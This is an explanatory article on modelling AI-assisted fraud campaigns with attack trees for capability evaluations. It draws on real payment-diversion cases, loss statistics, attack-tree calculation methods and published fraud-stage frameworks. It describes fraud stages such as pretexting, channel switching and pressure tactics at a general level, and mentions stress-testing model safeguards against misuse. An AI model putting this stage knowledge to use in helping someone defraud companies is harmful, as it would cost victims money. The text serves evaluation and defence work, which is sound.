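# Modelling AI-assisted fraud campaigns with attack trees for capability evaluations

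## Fraud campaigns and what capability evaluations try to measure

Attack-tree modelling of AI-assisted fraud is a way to estimate how much an AI system could help someone carry out a fraud from start to finish. To steal a company's money, a fraudster usually has to find out who can authorise a payment, make contact, keep up a lie for days or weeks, get the payment sent, and move the money before a bank can freeze it. Most tests of AI systems cover one small part of that work. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps, so that an evaluator can test the steps separately and then combine the results.

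### A payment-diversion case

The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes a fraud that took four days. On 24 March 2025 someone posing as a multinational company's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and told him to join a video conference about restructuring the regional business and to contact a partner at a law firm. The "lawyer" then phoned and stressed that the project was confidential, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting in which the fraudsters used deepfakes, AI-generated likenesses of real people, to impersonate the chief executive and others. On 26 March he sent just over US$499,000 to another local company's account.

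The fraudsters controlled that account and moved more than US$494,000 of the money to Hong Kong. On 27 March they asked for another US$1.4 million, which made the director suspicious. He alerted his company's bank, the bank alerted the police, and by the following day the Hong Kong police had withheld everything that had arrived there. The Singapore police seized the remaining US$5,000 or so.

Most of the subject's vocabulary applies to this case. *Social engineering* means deceiving a person into handing over money, information or access. The *pretext* is the false identity and story that make the request look legitimate. Here the story was a restructuring, with a lawyer and a confidentiality agreement. The agreement presumably also gave the director a reason not to ask his colleagues. *Channel switching* means moving the target from one means of contact to another, as these fraudsters did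 from WhatsApp to a phone call to a video meeting. *Payment diversion* means causing a payment to go to an account the fraudster controls while the victim believes the payment is legitimate.

The usual official name for this kind of crime is *business email compromise*, which is slightly misleading because the police account of the Singapore case mentions no email. The term covers fraud in which someone poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, or takes over their mailbox, to obtain a payment or data. In a more familiar version, a commodity trading firm in Singapore received an email in April 2026 from what looked like its regular supplier, giving new bank details, and paid US$6.6 million to an account in Oman the next day. The Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leads To The Recovery Of Over USD 6.6 Million* (2026) mentions a look-alike email address but no phone call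 or video. A day after the payment, the real supplier told the firm that its bank account had not changed, which exposed the fraud, and the police recovered the full sum.

### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime from the public. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion in 2024. Losses across all types of crime came to $20.9 billion, of which the FBI classes $17.7 billion as cyber-enabled fraud. Business email compromise made up about 2.5% of all complaints but nearly 15% of the losses. Its average loss was around $123,000 per complaint, some six times the average for all crimes.

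The total covers only losses reported to one American body, including almost $1.6 billion from complainants in other countries. Analysts give each complaint a single crime type, remove duplicates as far as they can, and may revise a loss when an investigation turns up something new. The news site CyberScoop pointed out that an unknown number of victims never report the crime. The true figure is therefore probably higher, but nobody can tell from the complaints alone how much higher.

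British figures come from the banks. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, puts all payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases. It has no category called business email compromise. The nearest are invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal redirects a payment meant for a real payee (£41.3 million, 2,305 cases), and CEO fraud (£5.6 million, 197 cases). The figures include money the banks later recovered, and they count each account, rather than each person, as a case. They exclude failed attempts.

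Losses in both British categories fell in 2025, CEO fraud by more than half, while the American total rose by about 10%. These trends are hard to compare because the American figures come from victims' complaints and the British figures from cases confirmed by banks, and the categories do not match.

For evaluating AI systems, the more serious gap is that neither body knows how many times fraudsters tried. Without that number, evaluators can't calculate a success rate to compare when a new tool arrives. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints in 2025 as "AI related", with losses of $893 million, but the label means only that the information in the complaint contains a reference to AI. Victims may wrongly suspect AI or fail to notice it. Even when they are right that AI was used, the label doesn't show whether the fraud would have worked just as well without it.

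### Capability, safeguards, uplift and harm

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system could help someone cause serious harm, or cause it by itself, by giving the system a task under controlled conditions. Crime statistics are no substitute, because they are published months after the event and, as the FBI's label shows, cannot isolate the contribution of AI from everything else. People use the term "dangerous-capability evaluation" for at least four different measurements, and a result on one can be nearly worthless as evidence about another.

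An evaluator might test whether a model can play the supposed lawyer on the phone, which means answering an unexpected question, staying consistent with what the false finance chief has already written, and keeping the story going over a second day. To measure this *capability* fairly, the evaluator needs a version of the model that does not refuse, because otherwise a low score may mean only that the model declined to take part.

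*Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help it is able to give. To test them, the evaluator has to make a serious effort to get past them in the version that customers use, with all its refusals in place. A good result is evidence about that product on that date. Fraud is hard to safeguard against because so much of the work looks like ordinary office work, such as summarising who runs a company's finance department or drafting a polite note about an overdue invoice. Safeguards offer much weaker protection where a developer has published the model for download, since users can then alter it.

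*Uplift* is the improvement in an attacker's results with an AI system, compared with the same attacker using other available tools or help, including search engines, older models and hired accomplices. A model that writes excellent business English gives little uplift to a fraudster who already writes it, but perhaps a great deal to one who does not. Showing that a model can do something impressive, or that a fraudster used AI, is therefore not enough to establish uplift.

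Two of the Singapore cases illustrate the last point. Fraudsters obtained about half a million dollars through the deepfake meeting of 2025. In April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026), a fraudster posing as the chairman of a company's headquarters made a WhatsApp call to the chief executive of its Singapore business and put him in charge of a supposed acquisition. The chief executive had his finance chief arrange the money, and the company transferred US$36.3 million over the next several days. The police mention no deepfake in that case. The two cases show that a plain phone call can sometimes achieve what other fraudsters staged a whole meeting to achieve, but they cannot settle what AI adds on average, and the caller may have used a cloned voice that nobody detected.

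*Harm* is what victims suffer. It depends on the model, how many criminals use it, whether they would otherwise have committed some other fraud, and how quickly banks and police react. In the 2025 case, the deception worked at every step until the second demand, but the company still recovered all or nearly all of its money. An evaluator who measured only the deception would have recorded a complete success for the attacker.

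### Why a score for one email does not answer the question

In the easiest fraud test to run, the evaluator asks a model for a phishing email, an unsolicited message that pretends to come from a trusted sender, and then has people rate it or counts how many recipients respond. This test is also the most limited, because it measures a real step in a fraud campaign but leaves out everything after the first reply.

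Phishing and spoofing drew more complaints to the FBI than any other crime in 2025 (191,561), but only $216 million in losses, about 1% of the total. That is around $1,100 per complaint, compared with $123,000 for business email compromise. Part of this gap arises because each complaint is assigned only one crime type, so a phishing email that led to a large diverted payment is probably counted under business email compromise. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if most deceptive messages lead to little loss and the large losses come from the few that somebody follows up.

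Later steps fail for reasons that have little to do with how well anybody wrote the first message, so a test of persuasive writing would not detect those failures. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) alleges that a scammer posing as a contractor's employee got into a payment system used by the City of Portland and changed the contractor's bank details. The city's payment went to the wrong account, and it was still there when the FBI seized it in April 2025. Part of the reason, according to the FBI report, is that the account was already frozen. A month earlier, an elderly house buyer in Missouri had reported sending $1.3 million to it.

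Chance can also help a fraud succeed. The Australian law firm Bartier Perry summarises a court case, *Mobius Group v Inoteq*, in which a fraudster took over a supplier's mailbox and sent the customer new bank details for invoices worth about A$235,000. An employee of the customer phoned the supplier to check, as guides recommend, but the line was too poor to confirm anything.

Police forces publicise the money they get back, so these stories are not good evidence that the last step usually fails. In the US$36.3 million case, police had seized about US$20.8 million when they announced it, leaving some US$15 million unaccounted for. The FBI reports that in 2025 it froze 58% of the money at stake in 3,900 recovery cases involving several kinds of fraud, but in those cases a victim had noticed and reported the fraud in time for the FBI to try. The US$679 million it froze equals a little over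 3% of all the losses reported that year.

Some arithmetic makes the difficulty plainer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group sends 1,000 first messages, that 5% of the recipients reply, that 10% of those who reply make a payment, and that the group gets 40% of the payments out of reach. Then it can expect

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 2 successful thefts.

Now suppose a model writes better messages and the number of replies doubles from 50 to 100. The expected number of thefts rises from two to four only if the additional people who reply are as easy to persuade as the original ones, which they may well not be, and if the group has enough people to carry on 100 conversations. If the group could already manage no more than 50, the better messages only give it some choice about whom to talk to.

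Next suppose that the model writes no better than the group's own members, but at almost no cost. A test of quality would show no uplift. The group, though, can now send 10,000 messages, each as likely to succeed as before, and expect 500 replies. If it can hold only 50 conversations, the expected result is still two thefts. If that limit is removed, for example because the model can hold the conversations as well, the expected result rises to 20. Conversation is the *bottleneck* in this example, the stage whose difficulty or cost limits the whole attack, and the score for the email is the same whether or not the bottleneck exists.

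(The example fits mass fraud better than it fits the finance director's case, where the fraudsters had one target and put several people's worth of acting into him. For that sort of fraud, cheaper preparation might matter mainly by making more companies worth the trouble.)

Multiplying the rates together like this also hides how one stage affects the next. A director who has signed a non-disclosure agreement for a false lawyer is probably more likely to believe a false chief executive, so a rate measured on people who join the video meeting without that earlier contact would be the wrong one to use. The result also depends on how the evaluator defines the stages. The Singapore fraud of March 2025 succeeded if the final stage is "the victim pays", but failed if it is "the fraudster keeps the money". To measure how much an AI system helps with a campaign, an evaluator therefore has to decide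 which stages to separate, how to test the system at each one, and how to combine the results in a defensible way.

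## How attack trees work

To combine the results of separate steps, security analysts borrowed a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis, which dates from 1961. An engineer begins with an accident, such as the release of a toxic gas, and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the security version to Weiss, who in 1991 drew a "threat logic tree" of the ways to gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer. Weiss also described a calculation that analysts still use, in which they assign a value to each of the smallest steps and combine those values upwards to get a value for the top of the tree.

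Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out in *ATM* (2023) that fault trees are mostly about probability, while security analysts also want to know how much money, time and skill an attack takes. The difference arises because a burglar chooses how to break in, whereas a valve fails by chance.

The name "attack tree" first appeared in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari et al., 1998), written by a group sponsored by the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Attack Tree Origins*, an account by the software vendor Amenaza Technologies, places much of the earlier research inside an American intelligence agency, so the published history is probably incomplete. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, a member of the NSA-sponsored group, made the method popular with a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999), in which he explained it through examples and gave no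 formal definition. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) supplied one, and most later work builds on it.

### Gates, leaves and minimal attacks

The *root*, at the top of an attack tree, is the attacker's overall goal. Analysts divide it into subgoals, and keep dividing those until they reach the *leaves*, which are steps they can give a probability or a cost. A *gate* at each goal or subgoal determines how the items directly below it combine. An OR gate requires at least one of them, an AND gate requires all of them, and a sequential AND gate requires all of them in a set order.

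Schneier's example is a tree for opening a safe. With the labels that Kuipers reproduces in *Analysis of Attack Trees*, slightly reworded, it looks like this:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Threaten the owner
      - Blackmail the owner
      - Bribe the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to a conversation
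        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe improperly, so that it is easy to open later

A *minimal attack* is a set of leaves that together reach the root, but would fail to if any one were removed. Bribing the owner is a minimal attack on its own. Listening to a conversation works only if the owner also says the combination, so those two leaves together form one minimal attack. Bribing the owner and cutting the safe open is not a minimal attack, because either step is enough on its own.

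The tree has nine leaves and hence 512 possible sets of leaves, counting the empty one. All but three of those sets open the safe, and every successful set contains at least one of the tree's eight minimal attacks. An analyst can therefore learn everything the tree shows about how the safe can be opened from those eight attacks.

Mauw and Oostdijk define the meaning of a tree as the collection of attacks it describes, which they call an attack suite. Their example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, describes six attacks. The subgoals in between help people think, but two trees that look different are equivalent if they lead to the same attacks. A sound calculation must therefore give equivalent trees the same answer, and some plausible calculations do not.

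### Cost and probability for the safe

If no leaf appears in more than one place, and success at one leaf does not change the chance of success at another, the rules for combining values are short:

| Gate | Least cost | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Add the costs | Multiply the probabilities |
| OR | Take the smallest cost | One minus the product of the failure probabilities |

At an OR node, the attacker fails only if every option fails, so the analyst calculates the probability of success by multiplying the options' probabilities of failure and subtracting the result from one.

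Schneier puts the bribe at $20,000, and his text implies $60,000 for threats. The other costs in the next table, and all the probabilities, are made up. The last column shows the attacker's average profit if the safe holds $100,000, calculated as the probability times $100,000, minus the cost.

| Minimal attack | Cost | Probability | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the safe open | $12,000 | 15% | $3,000 |
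| Bribe the owner | $20,000 | 30% | $10,000 |
| Pick the lock | $35,000 | 10% | −$25,000 |
| Threaten the owner | $60,000 | 40% | −$20,000 |
| Eavesdrop | $15,000 + $50,000 = $65,000 | 50% × 20% = 10% | −$55,000 |
| Find the combination written down | $70,000 | 5% | −$65,000 |
| Blackmail the owner | $90,000 | 25% | −$65,000 |
| Install the safe improperly | $120,000 | 5% | −$115,000 |

Working up the tree for cost:

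- Get it from the owner: the smallest of $60,000, $90,000, $20,000 and $65,000, which is $20,000.
- Learn the combination: the smaller of $70,000 and $20,000, which is $20,000.
- Open the safe: the smallest of $35,000, $20,000, $12,000 and $120,000, which is $12,000.

And for probability:

- Get it from the owner: 1 − 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.7165.
- Learn the combination: 1 − 0.95 × 0.2835 = 0.7307.
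- Open the safe: 1 − 0.90 × 0.2693 × 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.804.

The cheapest attack is to cut the safe open, but the likeliest to succeed is to threaten the owner. The most profitable is neither of these. It is the bribe. (A heavier penalty for getting caught at bribery than at burglary could change that.)

The two root values describe different burglars, so it would be wrong to conclude that $12,000 buys an 80% chance of success. A burglar who spends $12,000 to cut the safe open has a 15% chance. The 80% chance requires a burglar who is prepared to try everything on the list, at a total cost of up to $472,000. Kordy and colleagues describe work by Yager that distinguishes an attacker who keeps trying options until something works from one who picks the single option with the best chance. For the second attacker, the analyst replaces the OR rule with "take the largest probability", which gives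 40% here. Neither attacker is very realistic. A burglar with $100,000 to spend, for example, could afford to cut, bribe and threaten, and would succeed about 64% of the time.

When the cheapest attack is not the most likely to succeed, an analyst can list the attacks that no other attack beats on both cost and probability. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, show that this list, known as a Pareto frontier, can also be computed from the leaves up. For the safe, it consists of cutting, bribing and threatening.

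An evaluator can also use the tree to express uplift by running the same calculation with two sets of leaf values, one for an attacker with the AI system and one for an attacker without it. Suppose a new tool raises the chance of getting the owner to say the combination from 20% to 40%. Eavesdropping then works 20% of the time instead of 10%, but the probability at the root rises only from 80.4% to 82.6%, and the cheapest, likeliest and most profitable attacks stay the same. However, if a burglar has no tools and refuses to threaten, blackmail or bribe anyone, so that eavesdropping is the only option, the same improvement doubles the chance of opening the safe. This is why Salter and colleagues described possible attackers' resources, access and risk tolerance before looking at the system's weaknesses.

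Schneier drew a similar lesson from a larger tree, whose root goal was reading messages encrypted with the email program PGP. Users at the time argued about how long the encryption key should be. But breaking the encryption was only one branch among many, and several others, such as recording what the victim types, were much easier, so a longer key made the messages almost no harder to read.

### Which calculations work from the bottom up

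Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when an analyst can safely combine values gate by gate. The main condition is that the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. Least cost meets this condition because adding $5 to the cheaper of two options gives the same result as adding $5 to both and then taking the cheaper. The least skill an attacker needs and the greatest damage an attack can do also meet it.

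Calculating the cost of defence step by step can give different totals for trees that describe the same attacks. Suppose a burglar has to enter a building and then either pick a lock or cut open a safe. Securing the building costs $10,000, and protecting against picking and cutting costs $20,000 each. A defender can stop an AND by blocking any one step, so the natural rule is to take the smallest cost. Stopping an OR requires blocking every option, so the costs are added. On this tree, the result is the smaller of $10,000 and $40,000, which is $10,000. If the tree is redrawn as a choice between two complete attacks, "enter and pick" and "enter and cut", each costs $10,000 to stop and the total becomes $20,000, because the calculation counts the cost of securing the building twice.

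Budde and Stoelinga point out that the total probability of success, the 80% in the safe example, does not fit Mauw and Oostdijk's scheme either. Calculating it gate by gate still gives the right answer as long as no two branches share a leaf. Redrawing a tree can break that condition, as in the second burglary tree, where the door appears twice.

### When two branches share a leaf

Real attacks often reuse a step. One stolen password may open several systems, and one bank account may receive money from several kinds of fraud. The diagram is then not strictly a tree, because a leaf can belong to two branches, but people still call it an attack tree.

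Budde and Stoelinga's smallest example can be pictured as a burglar who must get through two locked doors. Picking the first costs 3, picking the second costs 4, and a master key that opens both costs 1. The minimum cost is therefore 1, but the bottom-up calculation gives 2 because it evaluates the gate for each door separately and counts the key twice.

The bottom-up rules can also give probabilities that are too low or too high. Suppose the burglar has a 10% chance of picking the first door, a 60% chance of picking the second and a 5% chance of getting the key. The rules give a 9.0% chance of getting through both doors, but the true figure is 10.7%, because a burglar who has the key is certain to pass both. Now suppose two routes into a building both depend on bribing the same guard, who accepts half the time, and every other step is certain to succeed. The rules treat the bribe as two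 separate chances and give 75%, but the true figure is 50%. The second error is more worrying for an evaluator because it makes a campaign with a single point of failure look as if it had a backup.

A *binary decision diagram* avoids double counting because no path through it tests the same leaf twice. It is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, with identical continuations merged to keep it small. In the two-door example, the first question is whether the burglar has the key. If so, the attack succeeds at a cost of 1. If not, the next question is whether the burglar picks the first door. If the answer is no, the attack fails. If it is yes, the last question is whether the burglar also picks the second door, in which case the attack succeeds at a cost of 3 + 4 = 7. The minimum cost of success is therefore 1, and the total probability of success is the sum over the successful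 paths, 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.107.

Decision diagrams can take much more computing time than the bottom-up calculation. On a true tree, the bottom-up calculation visits each node once, so a tree twice the size takes about twice as long. The calculation on a decision diagram also visits each node once, but the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of leaves, and its size depends heavily on the order of the questions. Budde and Stoelinga prove that finding even the smallest minimal attack is NP-hard when branches share leaves, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every such tree, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In practice the diagrams tend to stay small, and a tree with 20 leaves has only about a million sets of leaves, few enough for a computer to check every one. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for a tree that people draw by hand and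 fill with experimental results.

Counting a repeated step twice is sometimes correct. A burglar who needs the same guard to look away on two different nights may have to pay two bribes. Mauw and Oostdijk allow for this by letting a step occur more than once in an attack. Budde and Stoelinga count each step once, as do Nicoletti and colleagues, who note that the simple bottom-up approach cannot represent a single action with several independent consequences. The right treatment for a particular tree depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the step.

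### Order and countermeasures

The steps under an ordinary AND gate can happen in any order, or all at once. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) gave the first full mathematical treatment of a gate that fixes the order. In the paper's example, an attacker can take over a file server in two ways. One is to get an ordinary user's access and then exploit a flaw on the machine itself, which works only in that order. The other is to exploit two flaws in the login software, in either order. Before the sequential gate came into use, some analysts treated every AND as if its steps ran from left to right, and others added arrows between steps.

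The attacker pays for every step whether the steps happen at the same time or one after another, so the order affects the total time but not the total cost. Two steps that take 15 and 3 minutes take 15 minutes in total if the attacker can do them at the same time, and 18 if one must finish before the other starts.

At a sequential AND, the probability of completing two steps is the chance that the first succeeds times the chance that the second succeeds *given that the first has*. In the Singapore deepfake case, the second figure would be the success rate among people who had already dealt with the false lawyer. If the steps are independent, the calculation is the same as for an ordinary AND. Otherwise, someone has to measure the conditional probability, because the tree does not supply it. When several steps depend on one another in more complex ways, analysts use Bayesian networks.

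With sequential gates, an analyst can easily draw a contradictory tree, in which one branch requires step A before step B and another requires B before A. Budde and Stoelinga have to exclude such trees from their method. In 2021, they listed the efficient analysis of trees that combine sequential gates with shared leaves as an open problem.

A plain attack tree represents the defender only through its leaf values. Schneier handled countermeasures by changing a value and recalculating. If the burglar has no special equipment, which presumably rules out cutting and picking, the cheapest attack is the $20,000 bribe. Suppose the company then raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, and the price of a bribe goes up to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the burglar switches to threats. The pay rise makes no difference to a burglar who has cutting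 equipment.

Kordy, Mauw and colleagues' *Attack–Defense Trees* (2014) adds nodes for countermeasures, which an analyst can attach at any level. A defence node blocks the attack above it, and the analyst can add an attack on that defence, then a defence against that attack, and so on. An alarm might protect the safe against cutting, and the burglar might try to disable the alarm. If the alarm works 80% of the time and the burglar manages to disable it 25% of the time, it stops 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of the cutting attempts that would otherwise succeed. The chance of success for a burglar who can only cut then falls from 15% to 6%, but for one willing to try every other attack in the tree, the chance at the root falls only from 80.4% to 78.4%.

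### What the method assumes

Every leaf in an attack tree either succeeds or fails. This suits an attack on a safe better than a fraud, where the victim may send half the money or the bank may recover most of it. The simplest fix is to choose the leaves carefully, for instance by separating "the victim pays" from "the money is out of reach", and to record the amount lost alongside the probability. Jhawar and colleagues describe an extension in which an attack has a curve for the chance that it has succeeded by a given time, instead of a single probability. Yager's version, according to Kordy and colleagues, adds gates for conditions such as "most of these steps" or "half of them", though each leaf still either succeeds or fails.

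The analyst also fixes the tree's structure before the attack, and no calculation will add a branch that the analyst did not think of. Schneier advised passing the tree to someone else for additions and repeating this, possibly over several months, while accepting that something may still be missing. Leaving out an option under an OR makes the attack look harder than it is, while leaving out a necessary step under an AND makes it look easier. Kordy and colleagues' defence nodes represent a defender's responses, and another extension that Jhawar and colleagues mention has triggers, which let one event activate another part of the tree. The analyst still has to foresee these responses and triggers.

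In a tree with only AND and OR gates, taking an extra step can never hurt the attacker. In practice, if a burglar threatens the owner and then offers a bribe, the threat will probably have made the bribe less likely to work or alerted the police. The 80% figure for the safe doesn't account for this, and for that reason alone is probably too high.

The same figure depends on the assumption that the attacker learns nothing. Each attempt's chance of success stays fixed whatever happened before, and the attacker never gives up on a hopeless route or gets better at a promising one. Estonian researchers, beginning with Buldas and colleagues in 2006, introduced attackers who make choices. As Kordy and colleagues describe it, these attackers weigh the gains against the costs, the chance of getting caught and the likely penalty, and choose the most profitable attack. In the original model they start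 all the steps at once, so the failure of one cannot affect the decision to try another. In a later version they take the steps in the order with the best expected result. Neither model includes learning in the ordinary sense, in which a fraudster notices that one story works better than another and changes the next call. Bayesian networks come closer because their probabilities can be revised as new information arrives.

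In *An ontological lens on attack trees*, Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection, that the formalism does not define what a node is. In published trees they found nodes that stood for actions, goals, states of affairs and even objects. One tree about an industrial control system had a leaf labelled "Database". An algorithm will accept a probability for that leaf, but the probability can't be tested because it is unclear what event it refers to. The objection does not affect the mathematics, and an evaluator can address much of it by writing each leaf as an event with a clear test of success. Their complaint that the method offers almost no guidance on how to divide a goal is harder to address. They suspect that two people working separately would draw completely different trees for the same attack, though they did not test this. One partial remedy they mention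 is to take the nodes from a published catalogue of attack techniques, so that different analysts start from the same list.

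## Ways of dividing a fraud campaign into stages

Evaluators can choose from many published lists of stages instead of inventing their own. The oldest describe computer break-ins. Banks have since written their own, and a few researchers have built lists around the deception itself. The lists differ in where they mark the beginning and end of a fraud. An attack tree also needs each stage to be a part of the campaign with its own aim and its own test of success, and the lists include items that don't meet this definition.

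### Lists made for computer break-ins

The best-known list comes from the American defence company Lockheed Martin, and Google DeepMind has since used a version of it to organise tests of AI systems. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military doctrine, where it means finding a target, engaging it and assessing the result. The word "chain" expresses the idea that a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. Their version for intrusions has seven stages:

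1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs a remote-access program and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the intruder sends it, for instance as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the intruder's code runs, usually through a software flaw but sometimes because a user falls for a trick.
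5. Installation: the remote-access program gives the intruder a lasting presence on the machine.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts the intruder, who can now operate it by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the attack was for, typically stealing data.

As an attack tree, this is a single sequential AND gate with seven leaves and no alternatives.

The Singapore deepfake case of March 2025 fits the seven-stage kill chain badly. The fraudsters presumably did some reconnaissance, and they certainly made contact, but the police account mentions no malicious file, installed program or computer under their control. Hutchins and colleagues say an intrusion needs a payload that breaches a trusted boundary. The finance director was already inside the boundary and had the authority to pay, so he completed the attack himself. Four of the seven stages don't apply, and three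 days of persuasion have to be classed as "delivery" or "actions on objectives".

The kill chain fits better when a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox, as in the Australian case of *Mobius Group v Inoteq*. But it covers only the first half of that fraud, because the fraudster still had to convince the customer that the new bank details were genuine.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much larger catalogue called ATT&CK. In ATT&CK, a *tactic* is the attacker's reason for doing something, and a *technique* is the way of doing it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026), the part about organisations' networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The tactics have no compulsory order, so ATT&CK is more a reference list than a sequence of stages.

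That index puts all theft of money under one technique. MITRE's *Financial Theft* (2023) covers business email compromise, ransomware, investment scams and cryptocurrency theft, and has no sub-techniques. Deception is listed separately, in MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), which describes attackers who build trust over several channels, including AI-enabled voice calls, to obtain things such as financial approvals. MITRE files this technique under Stealth, the tactic of staying unnoticed. That makes sense for hacking, where an attacker may manipulate an employee to avoid setting off an alarm, but in payment diversion the manipulation is most of the attack. MITRE's *Social Engineering: Impersonation* does recognise that attackers often pick people whose jobs let them carry out the attacker's goal.

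Others have also noticed that ATT&CK fits fraud poorly. *A Review of Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures (TTPs) of MITRE Framework* (2025) reports that few people used ATT&CK for business email compromise because nobody had developed a version for it. *FIST* (2025), which proposes its own fraud framework, argues that ATT&CK does not fully capture the social engineering and multi-stage tactics of real frauds.

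### Lists made by and for banks

FS-ISAC's *Leveling Up* (2025) comes from a body through which financial firms share intelligence. It complains that cyber frameworks commonly reduce "financial theft" to a single tactic (in ATT&CK it is only a technique, one level lower) and offers five phases instead:

1. Recon: choosing a target, collecting information and setting up infrastructure.
2. Initial access: gaining a first foothold against a customer, a financial firm or a supplier.
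3. Positioning: collecting or changing account information, for example by adding a payee.
4. Execution: getting the money sent, typically through normal business procedures.
5. Monetization: the method of payment that brings the money to the criminal.

FS-ISAC's main example shows how dividing a fraud into phases can help. One bank faced as many as ten attempts a day to take over business clients' accounts. Its fraud team could see the last three phases but knew little about the first two. The cybersecurity team traced those to search-engine advertisements that installed malware, and after the bank spent money on stopping the advertisements, the attackers went eight months without a successful takeover. Because this is a success story from the framework's own publisher, it can't show that five phases work better than some other number, but it does show that different people can see and stop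 different parts of a fraud. The boundary between the last two phases, execution and monetization, is less convincing, since FS-ISAC's chart of this case lists "bank transfer" under both.

MITRE built on this work with several large banks to produce its Fight Fraud Framework (F3). *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) presents Positioning and Monetization as the two tactics that a fraud framework needs and ATT&CK lacks. F3's other five tactics are Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Execution. For payment diversion, the valuable addition is Monetization, which includes converting stolen money and obscuring where it went. The Singapore fraudsters had the payment in their account within three days but then failed at Monetization.

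F3 covers persuasion less well. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) defines Positioning as collecting or manipulating data after gaining access, and Execution as running malicious code or initiating fraudulent transactions, but the finance director initiated the transaction himself. An analyst could stretch either definition to cover the false lawyer and the video meeting, so two analysts might well classify them differently. The first version of F3 also concentrates on fraud as banks see it, and excludes incidents that are purely social, physical or paper-based.

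### Lists made for deception

Criminologists use *crime scripts*, scene-by-scene accounts of how offenders commit a particular kind of crime, from preparation to getaway. Scripts for romance fraud and invoice fraud would have different scenes, so they don't provide a standard list of stages. Hutchins and colleagues mention a related approach by Willison and Siponen, who studied insider crimes from the offender's point of view and matched controls to each phase.

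*Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) describes two more precedents. Wood and colleagues extracted stages and scripts from scam-baiting calls, in which people deliberately keep fraudsters talking. Montañez Rodriguez and Xu (2022) adapted the kill chain to deception. Their Cyber Social Engineering Kill Chain still treats an attack as a series of stages.

Lee and colleagues' own list is for fraudulent phone calls and has six tactics: initial contact, trust building, psychological pressure, information gathering, financial exploitation and evasion. They used language models to label all 35,340 of the scammers' utterances in 5,645 calls, and the labels give some evidence about the order of the tactics. Of the 365 calls that reached a demand for money, about 36% did so without any information gathering. Fake kidnappers demanded money almost immediately. A language model wrote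 these calls, in Chinese, so the percentages may be far from those for real scams. Still, a chain that required information gathering would leave out over a third of the calls that reached a demand for money.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, uses a list with a different purpose. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, drew on British fraud law and on past incidents to identify six stages at which criminals might want information, and then asked models two questions about each:

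1. Planning and preparation: settling on objectives, methods, victims and tools.
2. Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance: looking for a target's vulnerabilities.
3. Falsification: impersonating people or organisations, and faking websites, profiles or documents.
4. Engagement and execution: making contact, building rapport, and deceiving the target into sharing information or transferring assets.
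5. Evasion: adapting to avoid detection, partly by learning from earlier attempts.
6. Scaling: using several routes to reach more targets.

This works as a set of topics to ask about, but as a set of stages to combine, it is much too coarse in the middle and ends too early. "Engagement and execution" covers everything from the first WhatsApp message in the Singapore case to the transfer two days later, so a model that writes good openings but cannot sustain a conversation would get a single result for both skills. No stage covers what happens to the money after the transfer.

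Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, divides the same stretch much more finely. His Synthetic Trust Attack Model has eight stages:

1. Reconnaissance on the target.
2. Persona reconstruction: working out how the impersonated person writes and behaves.
3. Identity synthesis: producing the cloned voice or face.
4. Channel orchestration: choosing the order of the channels.
5. Trigger activation: applying authority, urgency, secrecy and similar pressures.
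6. Decision compression: shrinking the victim's opportunity to check.
7. Compliance extraction: obtaining the payment or information.
8. Post-attack leverage: hiding the proceeds, making further demands or repeating the attack.

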